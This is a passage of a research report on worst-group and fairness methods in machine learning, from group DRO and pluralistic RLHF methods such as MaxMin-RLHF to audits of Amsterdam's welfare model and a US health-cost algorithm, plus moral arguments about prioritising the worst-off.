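Equal sampling almost closed the gap, with very little loss in performance for White people. Group DRO closed less than half of it, and its gain for Black people was not statistically significant. The comparison may be slightly unfair to group DRO, which had to use a different loss function.

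The success did not carry over to another hospital. Among 84 patients in London, the average-loss model already showed no significant gap, with medians of 0.886 for White patients and 0.879 for Black patients. Equal sampling lowered these to 0.885 and 0.872. Earlier work had traced much of the bias to parts of the scan outside the heart, so Lee and colleagues used one model to find the heart and crop the image, and a second to outline the heart. Combined with equal sampling, this raised the London medians to 0.928 and 0.920.

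### Adding records from other hospitals

Pfohl and colleagues suggest that when standard training serves a group badly, developers may need to collect more records from that group or more informative data about each patient. The extra records often have to come from another source. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding such records, using data from 12 hospitals in the eICU database. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another.

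At one hospital, adding patient records from any of the other hospitals raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients in the "Other" ethnic category. At another, accuracy improved overall and for White patients, but predictions for Black patients sometimes got significantly worse. Even adding more records from the same hospital could make predictions worse for a minority group.

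The target group did not reliably benefit when the added data came from the source with the most records from that group, the source where the group made up the largest share, or the source whose patients most resembled those at the target hospital. The calculations that favour collecting data assume that new records come from the same population as the old ones, but another hospital's patients may die or recover at different rates. Tan, Shen and Chen found that a model was less accurate for a group when it predicted the wrong overall share of outcomes for that group. The best results came from adding data and then recalibrating the model's predictions.

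## Experiments on language models trained on the preferences of several groups

When developers tune a language model on people's preferences, two groups can want different answers without either being mistaken, whereas a chest X-ray has a correct diagnosis even if the recorded label misses it. Worst-group training has helped neglected groups in small experiments with preference-tuned language models. However, a group can also have a high loss or a low reward because its members disagree with each other, its rewards have a different zero point, or its demands are extreme.

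### How comparisons shape a model

Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a reward model, which scores answers so that the difference between two scores predicts people's choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

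If A's reward is 2 higher, people choose A 88% of the time. Finally, developers train the language model to give high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues show that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of comparisons come from a group that prefers response A to response B nine times in ten, and 20% from a group that prefers B nine times in ten. A wins 74% of the pooled comparisons, so tuning pushes the model towards A for everybody.

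Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the mismatch gets worse as a group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In a test with simulated users, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time when the two groups were equally large. When the other group was ten times as large, its accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging underserves minorities, but its controlled data can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in commercial models.

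### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average preference loss with the highest group loss. The method's initials, GRPO, also stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated algorithm whose groups are sets of answers rather than people. The survey *RLHF* (2025) therefore renames the method Group-Robust DPO. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization to people with different preferences.

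Each group's loss is the mean DPO loss over its comparisons. The DPO loss on a single comparison is −log σ(βh), where h is how much tuning has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, β is a fixed setting, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model.

The algorithm updates the group weights much as group DRO does, but adjusts for group size. It draws groups in proportion to their number of records and multiplies the drawn group's weight by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where N is the total number of records and N_g is the number in that group. If a group has a tenth of the records, it is drawn a tenth of the time, and the formula multiplies its loss by ten to compensate.

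Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, so the model can answer Nigerians and Japanese people differently. They prove that with a flexible enough model, maximising the lowest group reward has the same solution as ordinary tuning. The extra weight matters because a real model may not learn every group's preferences equally well.

They tested the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had 309 to 712 records. Both the ordinary and the worst-group versions used a squared loss instead of the DPO loss. Over five runs, worst-group training lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy (the share of answer pairs the model ranked correctly). It also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. The paper presents these gains in graphs, without exact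 figures.

Training gave more weight to two countries, whose answers the model had already predicted worst before this stage. Ramesh and colleagues attribute those poor predictions to the base model. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most records, so a shortage of data would not explain why the model predicted its answers poorly.

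In simulated data, fixed extra weight for small groups helped only when groups differed in size. The adaptive weights also helped when groups were equally large but differed in their preferences. Ramesh and colleagues expect no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

### One preferred answer per country

The survey records the share of each country's respondents who chose each option, and Ramesh and colleagues describe their goal as matching those shares. But in their training data, the most popular option is the chosen answer and a random other option is the rejected one. Suppose 40% of a country's respondents choose the first option, 35% the second and 25% the third. The first option wins every comparison, and the data don't show that 60% of respondents chose something else.

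Training on the popular answer discards the size of the majority, so a 51–49 split produces the same training record as a 99–1 split. The squared loss is smallest when training shifts the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a fixed amount. On a two-option question that splits a country 51 to 49, the target is therefore the full shift toward the popular answer. If the developers instead drew the chosen answer in proportion to the survey, the best shift would be 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 of that amount, or one fiftieth.

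Extra weight on a country therefore pushes the model harder towards that country's most popular answers, and may leave its dissenters worse represented than ordinary tuning would. This is an inference from the experiment's design, because the reported results compare countries, not the people within them. The worst-group objective doesn't require training on the most popular answers. Developers could instead sample chosen answers in proportion to the survey, or treat dissenters as a separate group.

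### MaxMin-RLHF

Ramesh and colleagues need to know each person's group. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from people's choices:

1. Start with one reward model for each group. The developer chooses the number of groups.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own people's comparisons, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
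4. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest mean score. Adjust the language model to raise that score, and repeat this step.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary tuning produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so this test resembles Waterbirds more than the lecture example, where any gain for one group came at the other's expense.

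A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing 60 users from two groups. The algorithm had sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues tried three pairs of groups, and GPT-4 judged how often the tuned model's answers beat those of the original model (win rates in per cent, with the larger group first where sizes differ):

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
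| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF did best for all six groups shown. But it seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the first row is the fairest comparison. Its gains over that row range from less than one percentage point to eight. The test used only 50 prompts. If each prompt supplied one comparison, a win rate would have a standard error of about seven points.

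MaxMin-RLHF does less well when the minority is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, ran a similar film-review test and varied the minority's share of the data. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's mean score was 0.67 when it supplied 20% of the data and 0.59 when it supplied 1%. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81. A group's reward model is unreliable when it is trained on few comparisons, so maximising its score may not help the group.

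Mukherjee and colleagues use everyone's comparisons to learn the features that all groups care about, and estimate only the importance of each feature separately for each group. This method raised the minority's score to 0.73 when the minority's share was 20% and to 0.69 when it was 1%. On maths problems, where the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, the method helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%.

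### When a high loss means disagreement

Preferences also have a noise floor. Suppose members of group 1 choose A over B 60% of the time, and those of group 2 do so 90% of the time. A model that predicts a 60% chance for both groups has a loss of 0.67 for group 1, which is the lowest possible. Its loss for group 2 is only 0.55, although it badly underestimates how strongly that group favours A. Worst-group training would give more weight to group 1, even though only the predictions for group 2 can improve.

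MaxMin-RLHF has a related problem. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. MaxMin-RLHF may therefore treat a group as worst off because many answers suit that group about equally well.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) criticises the objective of Ramesh and colleagues on similar grounds, because that objective limits the largest loss rather than each group's regret.

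Random errors in people's choices also raise the loss. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that existing worst-case methods for noisy preference data are often too conservative. Their alternative accounts only for uncertainty about which answer people prefer, and amounts to penalising a model for being confident when the preference is weak. It made tuning more robust to noise, but it doesn't show whether a group's high loss comes from noise or from neglect of that group in training.

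### Comparing rewards between groups

To find the lowest reward, a developer has to compare scores from different reward models. People's comparisons don't provide a common scale for this. As *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains, choice probabilities determine the total reward of an outcome only up to an additive constant. Adding 4 to all of a group's rewards leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but it can change which answer MaxMin-RLHF favours:

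| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's reward | 4 | 2 |
| Group 2's reward | 0 | 2 |
| Group 2's reward with 4 added | 4 | 6 |

With the original numbers, the lowest reward is 0 for A and 2 for B, so the model should give B. Adding 4 to group 2's rewards makes the lowest 4 for A and 2 for B, so the model should give A. No number of further comparisons between answers could show which version is right, because both predict that group 2 chooses B 88% of the time.

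A developer can fix the zero point by convention. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better off each person is than if the model chose between two answers at random. This removes the constant, but the sizes of the differences are still hard to compare between people. In the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently get larger differences in reward, even if they don't care more about the answer.

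The method of Ramesh and colleagues avoids the problem of the constant because the DPO loss depends only on differences between rewards. But its losses measure how well the model predicts a group's choices, not how much the group gains from the answers.

### Extreme demands and exaggeration

A group that dislikes almost everything can have a large influence on a max-min rule. Suppose ten groups rate two answers from 0 to 10, and the ratings are comparable across groups. Nine groups give a moderate answer 8 and an extreme answer 3. The tenth gives the moderate answer 1 and the extreme answer 2. The rule selects the extreme answer because its lowest rating is higher, so the tenth group gains one point while the other nine lose five points each.

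The tenth group might also be exaggerating. If its true ratings were 6 and 9, honest reporting would lead to the moderate answer, and the group would gain by reporting 1 and 2 instead. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under MaxMin-RLHF. They can also gain under a method that maximises average welfare, where in the worst case one dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

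Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any method under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best average welfare, where k is the number of people giving feedback. They propose using the median of people's estimated reward parameters, because exaggerating a value that is already above the median does not move the median. Under further assumptions, this method leaves little incentive to misreport and approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of people and comparisons grow.

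Another reply is to exclude some demands. *Position* (2026) calls for a non-negotiable floor of objectives and accepts that this rules out many preferences people hold. Such a floor would, for example, stop a group from steering the model towards abuse of another group. But someone has to decide what belongs in the floor, and some extreme demands are not abusive.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may be harmed, similar to the ceiling on group losses described earlier. In the example above, a rule that no group's rating may fall below 1 would permit the moderate answer, which has a much higher total. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes another option, in which each group has a set of acceptable results and training brings the model as close as possible to results that all groups accept. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims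 for the highest average utility and gives the worst-off no special protection.

As of March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) described some of this work, including research on MaxMin-RLHF and its alternatives, as not yet settled practice.

### Different answers for different groups

A model often doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Brodkey and colleagues consider services that have some information about their users, for example from saved settings. Their algorithm uses one comparison per user to learn which mix of answers to give people based on their groups. It is designed so that, within every group, no fixed mix of answers would do much better in direct comparisons. The groups can overlap, and each group's benchmark is its own best result.

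Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and working from home. They divided each group's satisfaction under its best fixed mix by its satisfaction under the learned mix, so lower is better and 1 means the two are equal. The worst group's result averaged 1.08 with the algorithm, compared with 1.28 for a method that tunes one mix for the whole population and serves it to everyone. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with random coffees than with the mix tuned for the whole population.

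Comparisons still reveal little about how strongly people feel. If people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 98% of the time, the formula of Brodkey and colleagues guarantees each group just under half the welfare of its best fixed mix, even with unlimited data. No method can guarantee more in general from one comparison per user. Groups whose members share a favourite answer can do much better. People whose tastes differ from their group's may still get unsuitable answers, and the approach doesn't help when one decision affects everybody.

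### Groups defined by wording

In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the worst-group objective without training the model. They choose among 55 system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the user's question. Their groups are 24 ways of phrasing a question. In consumer finance, for example, the phrasings differ in language, signs of financial literacy, the level of assets mentioned, and whether the question is direct, confused or based on a misconception.

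An AI judge scored the answers from five language models on three measures: whether they diluted important information, how complete they were, and whether the reader could act on them. The method gives each system prompt a probability of being used. It minimises the worst expected score across the 72 combinations of measure and phrasing, while keeping the average score within 0.5% of what the best single prompt achieves. (Lower scores are better.)

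On new medical and financial questions, the worst-group method improved the worst score by 13.7% on average compared with no system prompt. Most of that gain came from using a good system prompt, not from the worst-group objective. Averaging the reported worst scores over the five models and two subjects gives 2.50 with no system prompt, 2.20 with the prompt that was best on average, and 2.17 with the worst-group method (lower is better). Compared with the best average prompt, the worst-group method made slightly more individual scores worse than better, although the improvements were larger and the overall average barely changed.

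Xu and colleagues define groups by how questions are worded and don't ask the model to infer anyone's education, income or health. They describe only the literacy comparison in terms of fairness, because people whose questions show little specialist knowledge may be less able to notice missing information. Signs of low literacy led to less complete answers in both subjects. The scores are easier to compare between groups than rewards are, because every phrasing of a question has the same checklist of information a good answer should contain.

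## What happened in deployed systems

Amsterdam's city government reweighted training data to protect chosen groups, then used the resulting model on welfare applicants. The case is direct evidence about choosing groups and adjusting data for them, but only indirect evidence about methods such as group DRO, because the city did not minimise the worst-group loss. A US health-care algorithm had a different problem, since it was designed to predict the wrong outcome.

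### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over this first check. Investigations can be hard even on people who have done nothing wrong. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes how officials can request bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and how payments may arrive late during an investigation. According to figures from a city policy advisor, more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to be justified.

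Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It did not use nationality, gender or age. The city had dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still wanted the whole project stopped.

Much of the public evidence about the model's errors comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests themselves and returned totals for eight groupings, including gender, Dutch citizenship and parenthood. The staff could not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results, but Lighthouse considers the new ones substantively the same.

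### Labels from past investigations

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Each was labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had wrongly applied it to migrants more often than to other people, the model could learn that bias.

The city also measured whom its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which few organisations do before deploying a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. The model was therefore not simply copying the caseworkers' choice of whom to investigate. The labels may still have been unsound, because officials can choose cases fairly and judge the evidence unfairly.

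Suspicious cases were also far too common in the training data. More than half of the records were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. Suppose that exactly half of the training records had the label and that the scores were accurate probabilities for those data. A score of 0.56 then means a 56% chance in the training data, but if only 7% of real applications need investigating, and nothing else differs, it means a chance of roughly 9%. The model would therefore flag people who probably have nothing wrong with their applications.

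### Which wrong flags to count

Lighthouse calculated several error measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that the model wrongly flags (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who don't need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
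| Share of flags that are wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off by the first three measures, and Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate is too narrowly focused on how efficiently the model predicts. This target was a form of equal-error fairness, not minimax fairness.

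The measures conflict partly because the groups have different recorded outcomes. The figures in the table imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labeled "investigation-worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 40 fewer of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and nothing else changed, the two groups' false positive shares would be equal. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would fall to 34%, closer to the Dutch rate, but their false discovery rate would fall to 28%, even further below the Dutch rate of 39.6%.

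Lighthouse goes too far in describing this sort of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they need investigating. A model that made no mistakes would narrow every gap in the table. But reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants, so it is unlikely to narrow them all.

### Raising and lowering the weights

Before using the model on live cases, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

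The city tried to correct only the differences by nationality. It raised the weight of some records and lowered that of others, in the directions shown below. The numbers are illustrative, not the city's actual weights. They come from applying the standard reweighing formula that Favier and colleagues analysed to equally large groups of Western and non-Western applicants, with 47% of the Western group and 60% of the non-Western group recorded as investigation-worthy.

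| Applicant's nationality | Recorded as investigation-worthy | Recorded as not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Raised (1.14) | Lowered (0.88) |
| Non-Western | Lowered (0.89) | Raised (1.16) |

With these weights, investigation-worthy cases make up 53.5% of each group, so the model is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk. Each group's total weight stays the same. Group DRO with groups defined by nationality would give extra weight to the worse-served group's records, including those that mark its members as suspicious.

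In testing, reweighting almost removed the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. It still wrongly flagged men more often than women, a gap the city had not tried to reduce.

The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting by nationality widened this gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Controlled experiments have also found that removing one bias can strengthen another. It probably happened in this case because nationality was not an input to the model. Reweighting could make the treatment of nationalities more equal only by changing how the model used features such as assets and addresses, and those changes also affected parents' scores.

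Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that even if reweighting reduced bias against migrants as a whole, the model could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The totals the city gave Lighthouse cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether he was right.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists it as April to July. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). At their usual rate of 7%, caseworkers would have flagged about 110.

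The differences between groups then reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the chance of finding a problem barely changed. According to a summary of the city's final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Based on the city's documents, Çapkurt also reports that the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process did.

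The accounts may report error counts from different stages. Staff used a checklist to review each of the 408 flagged applications before deciding whether to send it to an enforcement specialist. If they dismissed many of the flags, the model could have produced many wrong flags without causing as many wrong investigations.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Caseworkers went back to doing the first check, although the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

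### Why the results may have reversed

The weights alone can't explain the reversal. The city finalized them before the pilot, and in testing the reweighted model treated nationalities almost equally. The model was also harder on men in testing but harder on women in the pilot. Either something else changed between the test and the pilot, or chance affected the results. Reweighting may still have contributed, if it produced a model that was balanced only for the mix of people in the test data.

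That mix may have changed, since the test applications were at least a year older than those in the pilot. If the women who applied in 2023 had more complicated finances than those who applied in 2021, for example, the same model could flag more of them. Checking this would require comparing the two sets of applicants feature by feature, but the city could not release those records.

The staff who decided which flags were wrong may also have judged cases differently from the experts in the earlier test. If they confirmed suspicions about men more readily than suspicions about women, more of the flags on women would count as wrong, even if the model treated both sexes alike. No direct evidence shows that this happened, but the measure of bias depended on staff judgement, as the training labels did.

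Lighthouse suspects the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people, but does not think this explains why the bias changed direction. A low threshold could affect the gap between groups if many women scored just above 0.56 and many men just below it, but then the test should have shown a similar gap, unless the applicants or the threshold had changed.

Chance could plausibly explain the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,582 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 134 women and 110 men, that would match the reported 22% difference. The 95% confidence interval would then run from women being 3% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 54% more likely, a range that includes no difference. The true interval depends on how many flags were wrong. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, since the gaps for sex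 and nationality both reversed. However, these two results are not independent, because they come from the same applicants.

Finally, the pilot had no good comparison group. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could not tell whether the model treated applicants more or less equally than caseworkers would have. The Pulitzer Center story mentions a human reviewing the same applications at the launch, but Çapkurt describes manual checks only for those the model flagged. Without checking a sample of the unflagged applications, the city could not reliably count the cases the model missed or compare its miss rates across groups.

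The pilot is therefore good evidence that a gap closed in testing can reopen in use, but weak evidence that reweighting caused the new gaps. To tell the possible causes apart, the city could have randomly assigned each application to a caseworker, the original model or the reweighted model, and had the same staff check the results without knowing who or what had flagged them.

### Predicting cost instead of need

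It is uncertain whether the labels in Amsterdam were biased, but the evidence is much clearer for a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this algorithm, which predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Because Black patients had less access to care, hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score.

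The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores, and 17.7% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

Lowering the worst group's error in predicting cost might not have fixed this. Suppose care costs $1,000 per chronic illness for White patients and $700 for Black patients, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000. If a model predicts these costs perfectly from past spending, its loss is zero for both groups, and group DRO can't reduce it further. Yet a Black patient would need ten illnesses to qualify, while a White patient would need seven.

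Worst-group training could even amplify the bias relative to average-loss training, while lowering the worst-group loss. Suppose a less accurate model predicts a cost of $7,500 for a Black patient with eight illnesses, whose recorded cost is only $5,600. The patient gets a place because of the high prediction. If errors like this gave Black patients the highest loss, worst-group training would push their predictions down towards the recorded costs, and this patient would lose the place.

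The real algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an audit of its cost predictions would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing its scores with the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. Black patients had more illnesses than White patients with the same score. When the researchers trained a new model to predict the number of illnesses instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-scoring patients rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to test a combined prediction of cost and health on data from about 3.7 million patients, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

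This is one of the more encouraging results from a system in real use, and it came from changing what the model predicts rather than the weights. But it was measured on stored data, so it can't show whether patients got better care. The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, since people who rarely see a doctor are less likely to get a diagnosis. Worst-group training might be useful once the predicted outcome is a reasonable measure of need.

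### Other deployed systems

Some of the worst results come from systems whose operators did not try to protect particular groups. Rotterdam told Lighthouse it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse later found the model biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers, among others, and the city suspended it. France's social security agency confirmed it had never audited its own model for bias. Amsterdam's attempt had mixed results, but the city found a large gap before the model affected anyone and stopped the pilot within months.

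A model used by the Dutch benefits agency until 2020 suggests how risk scores can influence the evidence that later models learn from. Çapkurt describes it as a self-learning model for detecting fraud and mistakes in claims for rent and childcare benefits. The people it labelled as high-risk disproportionately lacked Dutch nationality, had a family income below €20,000 or had no partner. Staff knew the cases sent to them had been rated high-risk, but not why. Some told the consultancy PwC that they may have searched these people's documents more carefully to confirm the high scores.

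If staff look harder at one group, they will find more errors in that group even if errors are equally common in others. Suppose 10% of claims in two groups contain an error, and staff find 90% of the errors in the group with high scores but only 50% in the other. The records then show error rates of 9% and 5%, and a model trained on them will learn that the first group is riskier. Until 2019, the tax administration also used the model's scores to train other models, so any bias could have spread to them. PwC could not reconstruct how much the scores had affected individuals.

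Amsterdam tried to prevent this by using its checklist and training staff not to rely too much on the model. Giving one group extra weight would not have solved the problem in the benefits agency's records. To find out whether the groups really differ, staff would need to check a random sample of claims without seeing the scores.

Cases like these are hard to compare because few outsiders get access to live systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) makes this point about public employment and welfare services, but it is an exception. It independently audits a working public employment system, using five years of real decisions to track disparities through each stage of recruitment and over time. A similar audit in Amsterdam could have shown whether staff corrected the model's wrong flags or passed them on, and whether the gaps in the pilot lasted longer than one summer.

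## Moral arguments about who comes first, and experiments on what people choose

A designer who puts one group first owes the other groups a reason. Some researchers cite John Rawls, who argued that social inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. His theory supports worst-group training less than they suggest, partly because the group for which a model makes the most errors may not be the most disadvantaged in life. Other moral arguments also favour helping a group that a model serves badly, but most of them limit what everyone else should give up. In experiments, people who don't know their own position tend to favour the worst-off, although the result depends on the options and how experimenters describe them.

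### Rawls's difference principle

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He calls this condition the veil of ignorance and argues that people behind it would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic rights and liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance of reaching the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged. This last requirement is called the difference principle.

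In Rawls's example, it is just for entrepreneurs to have better prospects than unskilled workers if this encourages them to do things that improve the workers' prospects too. The inequality is unjust if the workers would be better off if the entrepreneurs had less.

The principle covers goods such as wealth and authority, and it compares the life prospects of typical members of social classes. It applies to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, such as markets and property. Basic liberties and fair opportunities take priority over it, so a gain for the poorest can't justify taking either away from anyone.

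Worst-group training, by contrast, uses a single model to distribute errors on one task between groups that a designer has picked. Scholars disagree about whether a company's model could belong to the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some include only institutions with the legal power to coerce people, while others go by how profound an institution's effects are. Amsterdam's welfare model would probably qualify on either view, and a film recommender on neither. Even for the welfare model, Rawls would ask whether the whole system of taxes, benefits and checks gives the poorest people the best prospects it can, which can't be determined from a low error rate for every group.

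### The highest error and the worst lives

Suppose a model screens scans from two clinics for a treatable eye disease. One clinic is private and has a new scanner whose images rarely appear in the training data.

| | Public clinic | Private clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' median income | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| Cases missed after average-loss training | 10% | 18% |
| Cases missed after worst-group training | 13% | 14% |

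Worst-group training puts the private patients first because they have the highest error. The model then finds four more of every 100 cases among private patients and three fewer of every 100 among public patients, who are poorer and less able to pay for a second opinion. If the difference principle applied here, it would put the public patients first.

The two rankings often agree in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that historically disadvantaged groups often get worse predictions as well. They mention pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in minority patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and so delayed their treatment. But a designer can't tell from error rates alone whether the rankings agree, and also needs to know how the groups live and how errors affect them.

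### Five positions on one choice

Even when the worse-off group is obvious, people disagree about how much weight its claims should have. For example, a disease might affect 100 people in group A and 900 in group B. Model X finds 60% of the cases in A and 90% in B, while model Y finds 64% in A and 80% in B. The table below applies five positions from moral philosophy to the choice between the models.

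| Position | Aim | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Make the lowest group result as high as possible | Y (64% against 60%) |
| Priority to the worse off (prioritarianism) | Count everyone's gains, but give more weight to gains for the worse off | X, unless finding a case in A counts more than 22.5 times as much as finding one in B |
| Guaranteed minimum (sufficientarianism) | Bring everyone up to a set level | Y if every group must reach 62%; either if the level is 60% |
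| Equality (egalitarianism) | Make the gap as small as possible | Y (16 points against 30) |
| Total welfare (utilitarianism) | Produce the most benefit overall | X (870 cases found against 784) |

Model Y finds four more cases in A and 90 fewer in B, so a prioritarian would prefer it only if a case in A counted more than 22.5 times as much as a case in B. A prioritarian might consider a weight of two or three reasonable, but would need an unusual reason for one that high. People who want to "put the worst-off first" may therefore disagree about this choice, depending on whether they mean maximin or priority.

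The case for a guaranteed minimum is strongest when too little help is no better than none. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* describes ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Prediction tasks rarely have such a clear threshold. Nothing in the numbers for X and Y makes 62% a better minimum than 60%, yet the decision depends on which minimum is used.

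### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

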